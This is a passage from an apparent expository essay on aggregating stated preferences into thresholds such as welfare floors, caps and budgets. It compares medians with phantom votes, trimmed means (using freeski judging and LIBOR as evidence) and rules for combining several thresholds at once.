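These are the evenly spread phantoms. Jennings and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no other strategy-proof rule has a lower expected total of squared distances. For the seven floors, the squared distances add up to 5,898 at 42.9, compared with 5,633 at the mean and 7,589 at the median. So the rule keeps most of the mean's advantage over the median by this measure, without giving people a reason to lie.

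The phantoms depend on the office's expectations. If the office expects low ideal values to be more common, with the density falling in a straight line to zero at 100, the third phantom drops from 42.9 to 32.0. The floor in the example drops with it, even though the seven answers are the same. Someone who objects to the lower floor can fairly say that the office's expectations influenced the result.

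Gershkov and colleagues find that in their model, where the private traits are independent and evenly distributed, each option should get phantoms in proportion to the share of people expected to like it best. Suppose the options are no floor, 20 and 50, with expected shares of a third, a half and a sixth. For seven people, the office would put two phantoms at no floor, three at 20 and one at 50. If four people then choose 50 and three choose no floor, the median is 20, a compromise that was nobody's first choice. Without the phantoms, the median would have been 50.

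They also show that, in a large population, the best rule of this kind comes close to what a planner who knew everyone's preferences would choose. This result is more reassuring for a national survey than for a committee of seven.

The office has to fix the phantoms before it sees the answers. Otherwise it can bring back the incentive to exaggerate that people have under the ordinary mean. For example, if it put all six phantoms at the mean of the seven answers, the median of the thirteen values would be that same mean, 36.7.

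### Majorities and missing information

Galton's argument about majorities fails in some cases for every choice of phantoms other than the plain median. For instance, four of the seven people would vote for 20 over 42.9. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about honest answers, so preferring the plain median requires a reason other than honesty.

Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, argue for the median without mentioning honesty. They point out that an office that asks only for ideal values doesn't know how people rank the other floors. Someone who wants 20 may prefer 15 to 50 or 50 to 15. They call a rule *peak-robust* if it never chooses one floor and leaves out another that could beat it in a majority vote under some rankings that fit the stated ideal values. They also require that changes in the most extreme answers don't affect the result. With an odd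 number of people, the median is the only efficient rule that meets both conditions.

This usefully extends Galton's argument by explaining why missing information favours the median, but it will persuade only people who already think a majority should decide. An office that chose evenly spread phantoms to give minorities some influence has already rejected majority rule.

Nakada and Yoshimura also consider a weaker condition, which allows rules that choose a range of values. With seven people, such a rule might choose everything from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, which is 12 to 60 in the example. That could help a committee narrow its discussion, but an allocation system would still need another rule to pick one floor.

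### Gaps, symmetry and valleys

Moulin's theorem allows people to mind a floor that is too low more than one that is too high, or the reverse. If everyone judges floors purely by their distance from the floor they prefer, their preferences are *symmetric*. This leaves fewer ways to gain by lying, so more rules are strategy-proof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, show that the additional rules are medians with jumps, which skip over parts of the scale.

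Such a jump can be useful. Suppose small top-ups cost more to administer than they are worth, so the office allows either no floor or one of at least 50. It takes the median answer, but if that falls between 0 and 50, it uses whichever of the two is closer. In the example, the median of 20 is closer to 0, so there is no floor. The person who wants 20 can change this by answering 30, which raises the median to 30 and the floor to 50. If they prefer whichever outcome is closer to 20, they prefer no floor and have no reason to lie. But if they would rather have a floor that is too high than none, they gain by lying.

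The office can avoid assuming that preferences are symmetric by asking people for their favourite among the permitted floors and taking the median of those answers. A single-peaked preference still has a single peak when some values are missing, so honesty is again the best answer. Massó and Moreno de Barreda note an earlier result that excludes the additional rules if, whenever everyone states the same value on the scale, the rule must adopt it.

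The more serious problem is preferences with valleys, such as those of recipients who pay for a low floor but benefit from a high one. No interesting rule is strategy-proof for every possible preference, but some rules can be manipulated by fewer kinds of people than others. Arribillaga and Massó compare median rules this way, calling one rule at least as manipulable as another if everyone who could ever gain by lying under the second could also gain by lying under the first.

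For rules that respond to the answers, their test uses only the two lowest and two highest of the *n* + 1 phantoms. A rule is more manipulable when the range is wider between its lowest and highest phantoms, and between its second-lowest and second-highest. The plain median has at least two phantoms at each end of the scale, so it is among the most manipulable. Evenly spread phantoms make a rule less manipulable because the second-lowest is at 14.3 and the second-highest at 85.7.

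The difference can be large. In the earlier case, the recipient with 75 units votes with six people who want 10, 12, 15, 50, 50 and 60. Under the plain median, the recipient gains 9.1 units by answering 0 instead of an honest 100. With evenly spread phantoms, the same answer lowers the floor only from 50 to 42.9 and gains the recipient 2.4 units.

Arribillaga and Massó's comparison doesn't measure how often people have opportunities to manipulate a rule, or how much they gain from doing so. Making a rule less responsive to people's answers is also an easy way to reduce manipulation. The least manipulable rules in their ranking have all their phantoms at one value, which becomes the floor whatever people answer.

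### Equilibria that nobody wants

Under a strategy-proof rule, nobody can do better than by answering honestly. But a dishonest answer doesn't always leave the person who gives it worse off, so the median can have bad equilibria, such as the one in which all seven people answer 95. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* cites Yamamura and Kawasaki's suggestion that average rules can be an alternative when a median rule has many such equilibria.

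Evenly spread phantoms exclude only the most extreme cases. When all seven people answer 95, one of them can lower the floor to 85.7 by answering 0, so they have an interest in doing so. But if all seven answer 50, nobody can change the floor alone.

Because of such equilibria, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2003) ask in *Secure Implementation Experiments* whether strategy-proof procedures really work. But they tested procedures that use payments, so their experiments can't show how often median votes fail. *Secure Implementation*, a theoretical paper on the same problem, gives one of these payment schemes as an example of a procedure without bad equilibria when preferences are single-peaked, but charging welfare clients for their influence on a floor would be hard to justify.

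A median vote might end in a bad equilibrium if the form includes a suggested figure and everyone copies it, or if people think their answer doesn't matter. A blank form and a secret vote should make this unlikely. In Puppe and Rollmann's three-project experiment, where participants knew one another's preferences, 89 percent of results were efficient under a version of the median, compared with 65 percent under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that bad equilibria seem to play no role in practice.

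### Whether people see that honesty pays

People may still answer dishonestly because they don't understand the rule. The most direct evidence is a 2014 doctoral thesis by Block in Karlsruhe, which compared the mean and the median in laboratory votes on a single number. According to Puppe and Rollmann, many participants whose vote didn't affect the median gave a dishonest answer, even though an honest one would have served them equally well.

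Puppe and Rollmann found the same pattern in their experiment. Only 19 percent of votes under the median were honest, but 60 percent would have served the voter as well as any other vote if everyone else had been honest. When participants knew one another's preferences, those in the middle position were honest 42 percent of the time, and the others 19 percent. Some participants said they had tried to confuse the others. These figures are only a rough guide to votes on a single floor, because the median had to be adjusted to fit a budget for three projects, and honesty was not always the best answer.

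Many of these lies don't change the result. If the people who want 50, 60 and 90 all answer 100, the median is still 20. But the office then can't learn from the answers what people want, which it may need to know when it reviews the rule.

Lies do more damage if people treat the median like a mean. Suppose all seven expect a floor of about 43 and exaggerate as they would under averaging. Four answer 0 and three answer 100, so the median is 0. The person who wanted 20 could have had that floor by answering honestly. With evenly spread phantoms, the same exaggerated answers give 42.9, the same result as honest answers. If the office expects people to exaggerate out of habit, this is a strong reason to prefer evenly spread phantoms to the plain median.

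A clearer procedure might also help. Economists call a procedure *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever someone has to act, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. A written vote that takes the median answer fails this test. Depending on the other answers, someone who wants a floor of 50 and says so may get 0, while an answer of 60 may give them exactly 50. To see that honesty is best, they have to compare the two answers with everyone else's held fixed.

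The rule that uses the highest answer can pass the test if the office starts at 100 and lowers the floor step by step until somebody stops it. Someone who wants 50 has no reason to stop it at 70, because if they wait, the floor can only get closer to 50, and they can stop it there. But this rule lets one person decide, and in the example the floor would be 90. If the office instead waits until four people have asked to stop, which gives the median, the rule fails the test again, because someone who wants 50 may still get 50 after asking to stop at 70, but may get 69 if they wait.

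For the median, a better approach is to show people the range of results their answer could produce. After a practice vote, the office could tell the person who wants 50 that, given the other answers, their answer could have set the floor anywhere from 15 to 20, and that answering honestly set it at 20, the closest to what they want.

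## Trimmed means and their incentives

Many organizations try to prevent exaggeration without phantom votes by dropping the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest. Figure skating and ski jumping use such a trimmed mean for judges' scores, and so did LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate in contracts around the world. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) quotes the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of financial regulators, as recommending trimmed means because they reduce the individual incentive to manipulate.

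People can gain from giving an extreme answer even if a trimmed mean discards it, because that answer still affects which of the other answers the rule keeps. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed*, call it a common misconception that nobody can gain from a discarded answer.

Suppose the office drops the highest and lowest answers. If all seven people are honest, it drops 10 and 90, and the floor is 31.4. If the person who wants 50 answers 100 instead, the office drops the 100 and keeps the 90, so the floor rises by 8 points to 39.4. The same exaggeration raises the ordinary mean by only 7.1 points. With trimming, the sum rises by 40 instead of 50, but the office divides it by five instead of seven.

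In general, let y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ₋₁ be the other people's answers, and let the office drop *t* answers at each end. Someone who answers *x* gets the result

(x* + yₜ₊₁ + … + yₙ₋₁₋ₜ) / (n − 2t),

where x* is *x* if that lies between yₜ and yₙ₋ₜ, and otherwise the nearer of those two numbers. For the person who wants 50, the two limits are 10 and 90 when *t* is 1. To get a floor of exactly 50 they would need x* to be 143, so they do best with any answer of 90 or more.

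People exaggerate under a trimmed mean, as they do under the ordinary mean, because the office averages their answer with others they disagree with. Under the median, the result is x* alone, so they have nothing to compensate for.

The common belief is partly right about people at the ends of the ranking. If everyone else is honest and the office drops one answer at each end, the people who want 10 and 90 can't gain by exaggerating, but the other five can. If it drops two at each end, only the people who want 15, 20 and 50 can gain. But when people in the middle exaggerate, the office keeps answers it would otherwise have dropped, which gives people at the ends a reason to exaggerate too.

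### The equilibrium under trimming

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) works out where this process ends. It assumes that preferences are single-peaked, the number of people is odd, and the same number of answers is dropped from the top and bottom.

Suppose *k* people answer 100 and the rest answer 0. After dropping *t* answers at each end, the office has *k* − *t* hundreds among *n* − 2*t* answers, so the floor is

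aₖ = 100(k − t) / (n − 2t).

If *k* is *t* or less, trimming removes every 100 and the floor is 0. If *k* is at least *n* − *t*, trimming removes every 0 and the floor is 100. Louis and colleagues prove that there is always a strong equilibrium, in which no group can gain by changing its answers together. The resulting floor is always the median of the *n* ideal values and the *n* − 1 phantom votes a₁ to aₙ₋₁. Unless the rule is the plain median, everyone who wants a higher floor than this median answers 100, and everyone who wants a lower one answers 0.

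With seven people and one answer dropped at each end, the phantoms are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Together with the seven ideal values, they give

0, 10, 12, 15, 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 80, 90, 100,

and the median is 40. No other floor can be a strong equilibrium. If the floor were above 40, the four people who want 20 or less would all prefer a lower one, and by answering 0 together they could bring it down to 40 or less. If it were below 40, the three people who want 50 or more could raise it to at least 40 by answering 100.

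| Answers dropped at each end | Phantom votes | Honest floor | Strategic floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 14.3, 28.6, 42.9, 57.1, 71.4, 85.7 | 36.7 | 42.9 |
| One | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 31.4 | 40 |
| Two | 0, 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100, 100 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Three (median) | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 20 |

Dropping one answer at each end increases the gap between the honest and strategic floors from 6.1 to 8.6 points. Dropping two at each end ignores more than half of the answers and still leaves a gap of 5 points, which only the median eliminates.

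The strategic floor moves towards the median because trimming removes as many zeros as hundreds, which increases the larger camp's share of what is left. The people who want a low floor have four of the seven answers, then three of five, then two of three, and finally the only one. In terms of the formula, the distance between a phantom and the midpoint of the scale is

|aₖ − 50| = 50|2k − n| / (n − 2t),

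as long as the phantom is not already at an end of the scale. Dropping more answers makes the denominator smaller, so the phantoms move outwards. When half of them are at 0 and half at 100, they cancel out and leave the median ideal value.

Louis and colleagues prove that, whatever people want, more trimming never moves the strategic result further from the median ideal value or closer to the midpoint of the scale. The results of honest answers follow no such pattern. In one of their examples, restated on a scale from 0 to 100, five people want 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100. If they answer honestly, the mean is 33.2, the mean without the lowest and highest answers is 22, and the median is 30. If they answer strategically, the three results are 36, 33.3 and 30.

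An office that trims survey answers to keep the floor moderate may therefore get a more extreme one. Trimming also reduces the influence of small minorities. Suppose a large survey drops the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers. If everyone exaggerates, a floor of 20 needs the support of 35 percent of people and a floor of 40 needs 45 percent. A group with less than a quarter of the answers can't raise the floor above 0 on its own.

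*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the journal version of the study, describes this as a choice between efficiency and equality. Trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the smallest one. In the example of seven floors, the average distance between the strategic floor and people's ideal values falls from 26.6 points under the mean to 23.3 under the median, but the distance for the person who wants 90 rises from 47.1 points to 70.

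### Why ordinary equilibrium is not enough

In an ordinary equilibrium, no one can do better by changing their answer alone. With any trimming, every floor from 0 to 100 is the result of some equilibrium, whatever people want. For example, seven answers of 95 are an equilibrium, as under the median, because the office drops any single answer that differs from the rest. The same is true of seven identical answers at any other number.

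Louis and colleagues consider most of these equilibria implausible, because everyone would have to guess the same number and then stick to it even though they could gain by changing together. They therefore use strong equilibria. Many games have no strong equilibrium, but one always exists here. They add that the prediction stays the same under a weaker condition, which only considers joint changes that the group's members would have no reason to abandon.

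People who fill in a form separately can shift a trimmed mean by exaggerating, even if they don't act as a group. Suppose the office drops the lowest and highest answers, everyone starts out honest, and people then change their answers one at a time. When the people who want 50, 60 and 90 switch to 100, the floor rises from 31.4 to 39.4, then 47.4, then 49.4. When the people who want 20, 15, 12 and 10 then switch to 0, it falls to 47.4, 44.4, 42 and finally 40. Each change brings the floor closer to what the person making it wants. A practice vote or last year's result might be enough for people to work out which way to exaggerate.

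### Groups of five in Cyprus

Louis and colleagues tested the theory with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, the students formed new groups of five, and each group chose a number from 1 to 100. The experimenters gave each student an ideal number, and the student earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the group's result. A third of the students combined their votes using the mean, a third used the mean without the highest and lowest votes, and a third used the median. Nearly all of them played 80 rounds.

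Everyone could see the others' ideal numbers. They could also watch the votes and the resulting number change for at least 20 seconds, and only the final votes counted. The experimenters mostly chose sets of ideal numbers for which the three rules should give different results, so the differences are probably larger than they would be in randomly chosen groups. The table gives average distances in points, from the 2019 working paper.

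| | Mean | One dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the result to the strategic prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the honest prediction | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the median ideal number | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the midpoint of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| From each vote to the voter's own ideal number | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

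With more trimming, the results moved towards the median and away from the midpoint, as the theory predicts. Where the honest and strategic predictions differ, a weighted average of the two fits the results best with 77 percent of the weight on the strategic prediction.

Dropping the highest and lowest votes brought people's votes only 0.75 points closer to their ideal numbers on average than under the mean, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two members of each group with the most extreme ideal numbers voted 16.8 points from those numbers, compared with 18.7 under the mean. This fits the observation that people at the ends often can't gain by exaggerating if the others don't. The two members between them and the median voter had more to gain by exaggerating, and they were no more honest than under the mean.

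Under the median, the middle voter's vote was only 2.8 points from their ideal number on average. The two most extreme voters cast votes as far from their ideal numbers as they did under the ordinary mean, but those votes rarely affected the result, so they had little reason to choose carefully.

The experiment is good evidence that people exaggerate under a trimmed mean when they can see how it helps them. It is weaker evidence about forms that people fill in once, because participants saw a live display of the result and could find the best vote by trial and error, without understanding the rule. Krumer and colleagues object that laboratory studies generally involve small stakes and unfamiliar decisions, so they looked for evidence among professional judges instead.

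### Judges on the halfpipe

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks on the way down a large channel of snow, and each judge gives the run a score of up to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and the result was the mean. The international ski federation then increased the panel to six judges, or occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Judges sometimes score skiers from their own country, so Krumer and colleagues could check whether they favoured compatriots less after the change.

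The study covers 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons. For each run, it compares the compatriot judge's score with the other judges' scores, allowing for how strict each judge was in each season. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

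The estimated bias fell by 0.240 points, or two-thirds, but the fall is not statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.168, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.57 points to a rise of about 0.09. Finding a significant bias before the change and an insignificant one afterwards does not show a significant difference between the two periods.

The results for smaller groups of runs are mixed. In men's finals, the bias fell significantly, from 0.635 points to 0.105. In women's finals, where the stakes are just as high, it hardly changed, from 0.477 to 0.468. Krumer and colleagues also counted how often the compatriot judge gave the highest score on the panel. In men's runs, this share fell from 28.1 percent before the change to 19.4 percent afterwards. An unbiased judge would be expected to give the highest score 20 percent of the time on the earlier panel of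 five and 16.7 percent on the later panel of six. In women's runs, the share fell from 27.9 to 21.2 percent, still significantly above the unbiased figure.

The larger panel could explain part of the fall. If the sixth judge gives the same score as the compatriot judge, the compatriot's lead over the average of the other judges shrinks by a fifth, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Krumer and colleagues point out that the effect can be no larger than this, and that the estimated fall is 66 percent. Their argument is good if the estimate is accurate, but a fall of one-fifth is well within the confidence interval.

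The judges also changed. Of the 55 judges in the data, 29 worked before the change and 38 after it, so only 12 worked in both periods. Some of the fall may reflect fairer newcomers. Around the 2019/20 season, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores, which could have discouraged favouritism with or without trimming.

Even if trimming did make judges fairer, it may have done so through concern for their reputations. The official results mark the dropped scores, so anyone can see which judges gave extreme scores, and judges who often do so may get less work. Krumer and colleagues suggest that this risk could outweigh the wish to help a compatriot. An anonymous survey carries no such risk, because nobody knows whose answers the office dropped.

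A judge can still help a skier with a score that the rule drops. In one run that Krumer and colleagues reproduce, the six scores were 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42, and the trimmed mean was 56.75. If the judge who gave 53 had given 100, the trimmed mean would have risen by 1.75 points to 58.5, while the untrimmed mean would have risen by 7.8 points. Trimming works much better here than in the example of seven floors because the other high scores were close together, so dropping the 100 brought in only a 60. When people disagree as much as they do about floors, the answer that replaces the dropped one may itself be extreme.

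### Banks and LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to measure what it cost large banks to borrow from one another. Every London business day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 o'clock. The calculation agent dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of these rates and averaged the rest. In 2012, the panels had 6 to 18 banks, depending on the currency. Euribor, a similar rate for the euro, had 43 panel banks, and its agent dropped about 15 percent of the rates at each end.

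Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on these rates, so a bank could profit from very small changes. According to Eisl and colleagues, Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it would gain or lose 68 million euros for each hundredth of a percentage point the rates moved. In 2012, American regulators fined Barclays 200 million dollars for false reports and attempted manipulation going back to 2005, and UBS agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars later that year. The evidence against Barclays included messages between its traders and the employees who reported its rates. The reported rates alone would have been weak evidence, since banks often moved from one end of the ranking to the other within days.

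Even a bank with no trades at stake had a reason to underreport its borrowing cost during the financial crisis, because a high figure could make it look as if it was in trouble. Bonaldi (2024) finds that the wish to look creditworthy was the main cause of systematic misreporting from 2007 to 2010. At the worst point of the crisis, the published LIBOR was on average 25 basis points below the lowest estimate of what honest reports would have produced.

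Eisl and colleagues calculated how far banks could have moved three of these rates between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day, they changed the lowest report to match the highest and recalculated the result. On 29 June 2012, for example, the seven reports for the Australian dollar were 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 percent. With the lowest and highest dropped, the average was 4.004. If the bank that reported 3.90 had reported 4.03, the rule would have dropped the 3.99 and one of the two 4.03s, and the average would have been 4.012.

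They repeated the calculation for two or three banks acting together, and for the ordinary mean and the median. The table gives the average change in basis points, with panel sizes as of June 2012.

| Rule | Australian dollar, 7 banks: one bank / three banks | US dollar, 18 banks: one bank / three banks | Euribor, 43 banks: one bank / three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.46 / 3.28 | 0.74 / 1.88 | 0.37 / 0.97 |
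| Trimmed mean | 1.13 / 3.47 | 0.45 / 1.50 | 0.17 / 0.54 |
| Median | 0.98 / 3.82 | 0.27 / 1.14 | 0.08 / 0.27 |

For a single bank, trimming reduced the possible effect on the US dollar rate by about 40 percent, and the median would have reduced it by about as much again. But the remaining 0.45 basis points would have been worth about 30 million euros to a bank with as much at stake as Deutsche Bank. *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017), the final version of the study, also concludes that other ways of calculating the rates could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

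The ranking reverses when three banks act together on the smallest panel, which has seven or eight banks. They can move the median further than the mean, because they need only one or two more reports on their side to control the median. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) describes research that analyses the manipulation of Libor and Euribor as the work of a cartel and finds that the rates would remain vulnerable to collusion even after the reforms planned for that year.

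These figures show only what banks could have done. The calculation assumes that the actual reports were honest, although some were not, and that the other banks would have reported the same rates under a different rule. Krumer and colleagues make a similar criticism, because nobody observed how the banks would have behaved without trimming.

### Facts and preferences

People answering a survey on floors state the floor they want, but LIBOR banks had to report their borrowing costs and halfpipe judges have to report the quality of a run. A bank or judge may want a result that has nothing to do with the truth. For example, a bank that profits from a high rate wants the published rate to be as high as possible. Using the median can limit the damage from a false report, but it gives such a bank no reason to report its real borrowing cost, because strategy-proofness only means that people do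 best by stating the result they want.

A survey on floors asks people which result they want, so the median's guarantee applies as long as their preferences have a single peak. This also changes what a group can achieve by misreporting. The three banks in the calculation had the lowest reports but wanted a high rate, so they could raise the median by moving their reports above it. The three people who want floors of 50, 60 and 90 are already above the median, so they can't raise it by exaggerating.

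The Cyprus experiment is the closest comparison because its participants also voted for the results they wanted. Respondents to a typical survey get much less information and no practice, which should reduce exaggeration, but they may have more at stake than the few euros at stake in the experiment.

The freeski results are weak evidence of whether survey respondents would be honest, because the judges had reputations to protect. Publishing respondents' names with their answers might create similar pressure, but it could also make people less honest. Banks understated their costs partly because others could see their individual reports. People who had to name a floor in public might likewise choose one that makes them look generous or that their employer would approve of.

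An office that trims the answers should also be careful how it explains the rule. If the form said that exaggerating is pointless because the office ignores extreme answers, some people would believe it and answer honestly. But in the example, when the office drops one answer at each end, that claim is false for five of the seven people. Those who noticed would gain by exaggerating, at the expense of those who trusted the form.

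## Setting several thresholds at once

A grant committee may need both a minimum and a maximum grant, and a welfare office may need separate floors for food, housing and heating. The simplest method is to ask everyone for all the numbers and take the mean or median of each separately. But the resulting numbers may not fit together, even if each person's own numbers do.

### A floor and a cap

In the example of five recipients, the floor can't end up above the cap, because no floor can be higher than the average share and no cap can be lower. But if a committee hasn't decided how many grants to award, its floor can end up above its cap. Suppose the committee's seven members want these limits, in thousands of dollars.

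| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Cap | 30 | 35 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 120 |

The median floor is 20 and the median cap is 60, while the mean floor is 36.7 and the mean cap is 65. Both rules keep the floor below the cap, and always do if each member's floor is below that member's own cap. This holds for the mean because the mean cap minus the mean floor equals the average of the members' own differences, which are all positive.

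If an odd number *n* of members each state a floor and a higher cap, the median cap is above the median floor, F. At least (n + 1)/2 members state a floor of F or more, so at least (n + 1)/2 state a cap above F. If the median cap were F or less, at least (n + 1)/2 other members would have to state a cap of F or less, which would require at least n + 1 members when there are only n.

The same counting works at every place in the ranking, so the third-lowest floor, for example, is always below the third-lowest cap. The floor therefore stays below the cap under any quantile rule or trimmed mean, as long as the office applies the same rule to both. But suppose the office thinks a floor that is too low does twice as much harm as one that is too high, and a cap that is too high does twice as much harm as one that is too low. It would then use the fifth-lowest floor, which is 50 here, and the third-lowest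 cap, which is 40, and no grant can satisfy both.

### When the best floor depends on the cap

With separate medians, people still do best by reporting their true preferences if each person's preferences over floors have a single peak that doesn't depend on the cap, and their preferences over caps have a single peak that doesn't depend on the floor. But many people judge the two together, because a cap can raise money for a floor.

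Suppose the system for the five recipients uses whatever the cap takes from the richest to lift the poorest, and collects anything still needed from everyone above the floor. A cap of 195 takes 55 units from the richest recipient, exactly the amount needed for a floor of 50. One voter likes this combination best because the recipients with 75 and 130 units lose nothing.

Two other voters want floors of 20 and 60 and no cap, so there will be no cap whatever this voter says. If this voter honestly answers 50, the median floor is 50, and the recipients with 75 and 130 units drop to 65.9 and 114.3. Without a cap, the voter would prefer a floor of 20, which takes only about one unit from each of those two recipients, and can get it by answering 20.

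The office could settle the cap first and ask about the floor afterwards. People could then safely be honest about the floor, but some might misstate their ideal cap to influence which floors the others ask for.

Groups can also gain by trading votes across thresholds, which they can't do when there is only one. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that separate medians are strategy-proof for individuals but not for groups. Suppose one person cares mostly about the floor and wants 50 with no cap, a second cares mostly about the cap and wants 195 with a floor of 20, and a third wants a floor of 20 and no cap. If all three vote honestly, the medians are a floor of 20 and no cap. If the first two each support the other's main demand, the medians become a floor of 50 and a cap of 195, which both may prefer.

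### Floors that share a budget

Suppose an office must spend exactly 100 units per household on guaranteed minimum amounts of food, housing and heating, and sets each minimum at the median of the amounts people prefer. With only two goods and an odd number of people, the medians would add up to 100, because anyone who asks for more of one good asks for equally less of the other. With three goods they may not. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, three people each split the budget equally between a different pair of goods, so the median is 50 for each good and the total is 150.

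| | Food | Housing | Heating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants food and housing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Wants food and heating | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Wants housing and heating | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Mean | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |

The medians add up to one and a half times the budget. They can also add up to less than the budget. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three people each want to spend everything on a different good, so all three medians are 0.

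The means always add up to 100, because the sum of the means equals the mean of the sums, and everyone's sum is 100. Averaging also works if people state quantities and each good has a fixed price.

### Quantities that multiply

The mean also fails when one number is the product of two others. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and GDP, and who all agree that GDP is the product of the first two.

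| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

The mean GDP is about 74 billion euros lower than the product of mean productivity and mean employment. This is because the experts who expect high productivity expect low employment, so none of them multiplies two high values. A welfare office would have the same problem if it asked people how much to guarantee each household, how many households to cover and how much to spend in total, then averaged the answers to each question separately.

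Dietrich and List prove that no rule can avoid such problems without giving up something else. Their theorem covers cases in which some set of three or more values is inconsistent, although the values become consistent if any one of them is left open. A budget for three goods is such a case, since 50, 50 and 50 exceed the budget but any two of them fit. A floor and a cap alone are not, because there are only two numbers. In the cases it covers, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

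- *Universality*: the rule works for every combination of answers, as long as each person's own answers are consistent.
- *Collective rationality*: the results are always consistent with one another.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who gave which answer.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: if a group splits between two complete sets of answers and one set wins, the other set would win if the two sides swapped answers.
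- *Issuewise independence*: the result for each number depends only on people's answers about that number.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: the result stays the same if someone gives up their own answers and adopts the group's.

When a group divides a fixed budget among three goods, taking the median for each good separately violates collective rationality because the medians may not add up to the budget. Taking the mean violates reinforcement monotonicity because the result can change when someone switches their answer to match it. For instance, if half of a group says 10 for one good and the other half says 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15.

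Dietrich and List show that a rule without reinforcement monotonicity or without issuewise independence lets people manipulate the result. In the cases their theorem covers, every rule that meets the other four conditions is therefore manipulable. They count a rule as manipulable if anyone can ever move a single number towards the value they consider right, even if this moves other numbers further away. That is a strict standard for a budget, because someone who gets closer to their ideal on food may lose more on heating.

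They suggest two solutions. Medians are consistent if people can be lined up so that each number steadily rises or steadily falls along the line. For example, if three people want to divide the budget 60/25/15, 50/30/20 and 40/35/25, the middle person has the median answer for every good. But an office can't count on people's answers fitting this pattern.

The alternative is to take medians for some of the numbers and calculate the rest, but the result depends on which medians are used. With medians for productivity and employment, GDP is calculated as 2,756 billion euros. With medians for GDP and employment, GDP is 2,900 billion euros and productivity is calculated as about 111.5 thousand euros. The choice matters even more for a budget. In the example with three pairs of goods, an office that sets food and housing at their medians has nothing left for heating.

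### Rescaling the medians

A simple fix is to multiply all the medians by the same number so that they add up to the budget. In the example with three pairs, this turns each median of 50 into 33.3. If every median is 0, Puppe and Rollmann divide the budget equally.

Rescaling can reward people for misstating what they want. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, which they state for three public projects, five people have these ideal divisions:

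| Food | Housing | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 85 |

The medians are 10 for food, 10 for housing and 60 for heating. They add up to only 80, so rescaling them to 100 gives 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The person who wants 20, 20 and 60 gets less food and housing than they want, and more heating.

If this person answers 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians for food and housing stay at 10, but the median for heating falls to 30. The total is now 50, so the office doubles each median and gets 20, 20 and 60, which is this person's ideal. The trick works because lowering the heating median makes the office multiply the other two by a larger factor.

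Puppe and Rollmann prove that honest answers are an equilibrium under rescaling if the same person's ideal amount is the median for every good and people judge each division by its total distance from their own ideal. The result therefore covers only some groups.

### Moving phantoms

In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) showed how to make medians fit the budget without rewarding dishonesty, by adjusting the phantom votes instead of rescaling the medians.

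For *n* people, the office uses the same *n* + 1 phantom votes for every good. It raises them gradually from 0 on a schedule it fixes before seeing the answers. At each stage it takes the median of the real answers and the phantoms for each good, and it stops when the medians add up to 100. They must reach that total at some stage, because they all start at 0, their total rises without jumps, and every median would be 100 if every phantom reached 100.

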